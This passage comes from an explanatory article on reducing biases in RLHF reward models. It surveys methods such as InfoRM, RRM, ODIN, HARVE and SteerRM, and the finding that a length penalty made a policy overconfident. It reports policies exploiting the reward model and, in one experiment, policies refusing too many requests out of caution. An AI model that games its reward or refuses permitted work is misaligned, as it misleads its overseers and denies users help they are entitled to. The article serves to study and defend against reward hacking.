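Suppose two features of an answer are its length and whether it contains the word "teapot". If "teapot" has no relation to preference in the data, keeping it adds information to the representation without improving predictions, so the bottleneck should remove it. If longer answers usually win, length does improve predictions, so the bottleneck should tend to keep it. Miao and colleagues present length bias as one of the problems the method addresses. In principle, though, compression can only separate features that predict the labels from features that don't, regardless of whether they make an answer better. It should therefore work better on chance errors than on shared ones, though a rare word that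 happens to predict the labels in a small dataset may also get through.

The compressed representation has a second use. Miao and colleagues found that answers that exploit the reward model tend to lie far from the starting model's answers in this space. They measure how far with the Mahalanobis distance D, which takes into account how much ordinary answers vary in each direction:

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

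where μ is the average representation of the starting model's answers and Σ describes their spread. Suppose z has two independent coordinates with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. An answer that is 2 units from the average in the first coordinate and 1 unit in the second has D² = 4 + 100 = 104. The second coordinate contributes far more because ordinary answers hardly vary in it.

If ordinary answers follow a normal distribution, D² has a known distribution, so one can calculate how unusual an answer is. With two coordinates, only 1% of ordinary answers have a D² above 9.2. Miao and colleagues flag an answer as exploitation if the probability of a D² that high falls below a set threshold, and they use the share of flagged answers to decide when to stop training. They also subtract a distance penalty from the reward, which they prove is equivalent to a form of pessimism in the compressed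 space. Like the uncertainty estimate from a single scoring head, it penalizes the policy for moving in directions in which familiar answers rarely vary.

Answers that exploited the reward model appeared as outliers across four language models and 15 datasets. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, policies trained with InfoRM beat the starting model more often than policies trained with a standard reward model did, and adding the distance penalty increased their win rates further.

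GPT-4 also judged which answers counted as exploitation in these tests, so the results provide little evidence about habits that GPT-4 tends to rate highly. Outliers aren't always bad answers, because a policy that learns to solve a problem the starting model never solved may also produce them. And if the starting model's answers already vary a lot in length, somewhat longer answers would not stand out.

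### Breaking the link between a feature and the label

Methods aimed at spurious features often change the training data. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adds pairs made by moving answers between prompts. An answer to the given prompt should beat an answer to a different one, whatever their style, so a short, plain answer that lost its original comparison can win against a long, polished answer to another prompt. This makes features that don't depend on the prompt, such as length and formatting, less reliable predictors of the label.

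Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) review this method and many others in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They report that a Gemma policy trained with DPO on RRM's rewards had a length-corrected win rate of 52.5% on AlpacaEval, compared with 33.5% with the ordinary reward model. The RRM policy's answers were also shorter, but the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

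*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) separates length from quality inside the reward model, using two scoring heads that share one network. The heads are trained so that one score correlates with length and the other does not, while their sum still has to predict preferences. Developers then discard the length head and train the policy on the quality head. Lamparth and colleagues report that the quality head's correlation with length dropped to nearly zero, and that policies trained on it did better than ordinary ones at the same answer length.

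Two later attempts to reproduce ODIN's benefit did not succeed. In one, the ODIN policy won 28% of comparisons with an ordinary policy and lost 31%, although its answers were shorter (206 tokens against 261). In the other, the ODIN policy's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval was 12.2%, compared with 19.0% for the ordinary policy. Its starting model had scored 17.0%, so the training run may have failed.

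### Editing a trained reward model

New data and new heads both require retraining. HARVE, the method that Liu and colleagues propose in the paper on legal and policy answers, changes only the weights of the scoring head. The score is wᵀh, where h is the network's list of internal numbers for an answer and w is the head's list of weights. The edit has four steps:

1. Choose the kinds of flawed answer on which the reward model does worst, and collect pairs in which it prefers the flawed answer to the good one.
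2. For each kind, average the difference in h between the flawed and good answers. This gives a direction that the reward model wrongly rewards.
3. Find the part of w that lies within the space spanned by these directions.
4. Subtract α times that part from w.

Suppose w gives a weight of 1 to accuracy and 0.6 to fake citations, and the method identifies fake citations as the only wrong direction. With α = 1, the weight on fake citations becomes 0. With α = 1.25, it becomes −0.15, so the reward model penalizes them.

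Across eight reward models, the edit made the model prefer the good answer more often, by more than 20 percentage points on average for the targeted flaws. It beat fine-tuning on the same examples by more than 13 points. On other kinds of flaw, the results ranged from 1.9 points lower to 4.4 points higher.

The researchers chose an α between 1.1 and 2.5 for each of the eight models. Because these values are above 1, the edits reversed the preference instead of just removing it. That is reasonable for fake citations, but when developers reverse a preference for something that is sometimes useful, the reward model can penalize good answers, as newer reward models do with long correct ones.

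Sun and colleagues propose SteerRM, which edits the network's activations instead of the head's weights. They wrote 500 answers with and without Markdown formatting and used a sparse autoencoder to find ten features that responded consistently to the difference. Setting those features to zero during scoring raised accuracy by 7.3 points on pairs where the wrong answer had better formatting. It lowered accuracy by 5.1 points on pairs where the correct answer had better formatting, as expected if the model had been relying on formatting there.

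They then applied the features found in one reward model to five others built on Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy on the hardest pairs rose in all five, which suggests that these reward models detect formatting through features from their shared pretrained network. The method partly explains this result, because the autoencoder was trained on the pretrained model and may miss features that developed during preference training.

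The models also depended on these features to different degrees. For one model from the Allen Institute for AI, accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3% on the hardest pairs but fell from 91.9% to 54.2% on the easiest. The models can thus all inherit the same feature, while preference training determines how much each one rewards it.

### A length penalty that made a policy overconfident

Lamparth and colleagues show that removing one bias can make something else worse. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a recent Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty for length:

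reward = score − λ · (number of tokens) / 100.

With λ = 8, an answer that is 25 tokens longer has to score 2 points higher to be worthwhile. They trained four times with each of three penalties, then asked each policy 1,000 trivia questions and had it state how likely its answers were to be right. The table shows averages over the four runs.

| | Before training | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
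| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on trivia questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. With the strongest penalty, the policy was slightly more confident and much less accurate, and its confidence became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. The penalty would have looked successful to someone who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy.

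The researchers call this reward bias substitution. They argue that the penalty stopped the policy from gaining reward through length, so training favored another feature that the reward model scores too highly. Confidence is a likely candidate because hedging takes extra words, and other tests have found that reward models often give hedged answers lower scores. Other candidates come from an independent audit of the same Skywork model, which found that it rewarded ten of 17 tested features that a strong AI judge rated unfavorably, including triple spaces between words and invented quotations from officials.

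The penalty clearly caused the decline, since the policies trained without it stayed close to the starting model. The 95% confidence interval for trivia accuracy is wide at λ = 8 (29 to 52%), but it lies below the interval without a penalty (53 to 58%). It is less certain that this happened because the reward model preferred confident answers. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure whether confident answers earned more reward during training, and stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15. A strong length penalty might also damage factual answers in some other way.

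In separate experiments, Miao and colleagues used the same kind of length penalty with three other language models. Win rates still fell late in training, and the remaining problem was that the policies refused too many requests out of caution. If the policies in both sets of experiments substituted a new habit for long answers, that habit depends on the reward model and the policy, so a developer can't predict it from the penalty alone.

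### Why a fixed test set can't show whether a bias is gone

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that developers cannot tell from any score computed on such a set whether a bias was removed or relocated, even if they know the true quality of every answer in the set.

The proof uses a simple case in which answers have three features: length, confidence and accuracy. Only accuracy matters, but the reward model adds up all three with equal weight. The correction removes length from the sum. The correction always looks the same on a fixed test set, but its effect on a policy depends on how the features correlate in the answers the policy tends to write.

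If β = 1 and the starting policy's features are normally distributed with variances of 1, removing length subtracts the correlation between length and confidence from the policy's average confidence, and the correlation between length and accuracy from its average accuracy. Four starting policies therefore give four different outcomes.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
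|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Bias removed |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, but a new bias |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Bias relocated, worse answers |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the third row, the policy's longer answers tend to be more accurate and less confident. Removing the reward for length makes the policy write fewer long answers, so it becomes less accurate and more confident. All four rows use the same reward model, correction and test set, so any test score is the same across them.

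The proof assumes that the test answers don't come from the starting policy, which is usually true of benchmarks. Despite the proof, benchmark scores help predict policy quality, though they can't prove that a particular correction worked. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Wen and colleagues, who trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise. RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with policy quality under best-of-n sampling and 0.61 under PPO.

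Ranking accuracy also does not reflect changes in scale. A correction that halves all the scores affects reinforcement learning as much as doubling the KL penalty would.

Lamparth and colleagues found a similar problem in an existing method that fits a curve of score against length and subtracts it. Across five reward models, the method reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when they pooled answers to all prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, the average strength rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. The pooled figure was misleading because best-of-n sampling only compares answers to the same prompt. When the reward models picked the best of 64 answers, the correction lowered the length-corrected win rate for two of the five models and raised it for two.

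They also retested Fein and colleagues' edit, which removes a single length direction from the network's final internal numbers. Four of the five reward models selected better answers after the edit. The fifth, which had slightly preferred shorter answers before the edit, selected worse ones, with a win rate of 46.2% against its unedited version.

### Testing the correction on a policy

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on removing biases from preference learning. Five had evidence that true quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of them it comes from the retests above. Twelve reported better policies but did not measure enough other features to rule out a new bias. The other thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on the quality of a policy's answers. None of the 30 measured how confident the resulting policy was.

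The researchers propose a test that compares policies instead of scores on fixed answers:

1. Optimize the same starting policy against the reward model with and without the correction, using best-of-n sampling or a short run of reinforcement learning.
2. Compare the true quality of the two policies' answers, with a judge that doesn't share the reward model's criteria.
3. Measure how features that the correction did not target have changed. For a length correction, these should include at least confidence and sycophancy.
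4. Report the spread of the reward model's scores before and after the correction, since a change in scale alone can alter the policy.
5. Repeat the test with a starting policy from a different model family.

If quality falls, they recommend trying weaker versions of the correction. If a weaker version improves quality, the original was too strong. If none does, the feature probably carried useful information that the correction removed.

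This test covers only the features that someone chooses to measure. Like the gold-reward experiments, it also needs a trustworthy judge of quality.

None of the methods in this section has clearly met the full standard. The table below compares their main experiments with that standard. The survey covers RRM and ODIN but not the other methods.

| Method | Effect on the policy's answers | Other features measured in those answers |
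|---|---|---|
| GRM | Higher gold reward with best-of-n and PPO | None in the main results |
| InfoRM | Higher win rates, judged by GPT-4 | Share of outliers, without identifying the features responsible |
| RRM | Higher win rate after DPO, for one starting policy | Length, which the method also targets |
| ODIN | Better at equal length after PPO, for one starting policy | None |
| HARVE | No policy test | None |
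| SteerRM | No policy test | None |

GRM and InfoRM aim to reduce overfitting in general, so their side effects can't be defined relative to a single target feature. Researchers could still compare the length, confidence and sycophancy of policies trained with and without them. Even a best-of-n test of HARVE would be informative, because its edits penalize the targeted directions and a policy might avoid useful answers that resemble the flawed ones.
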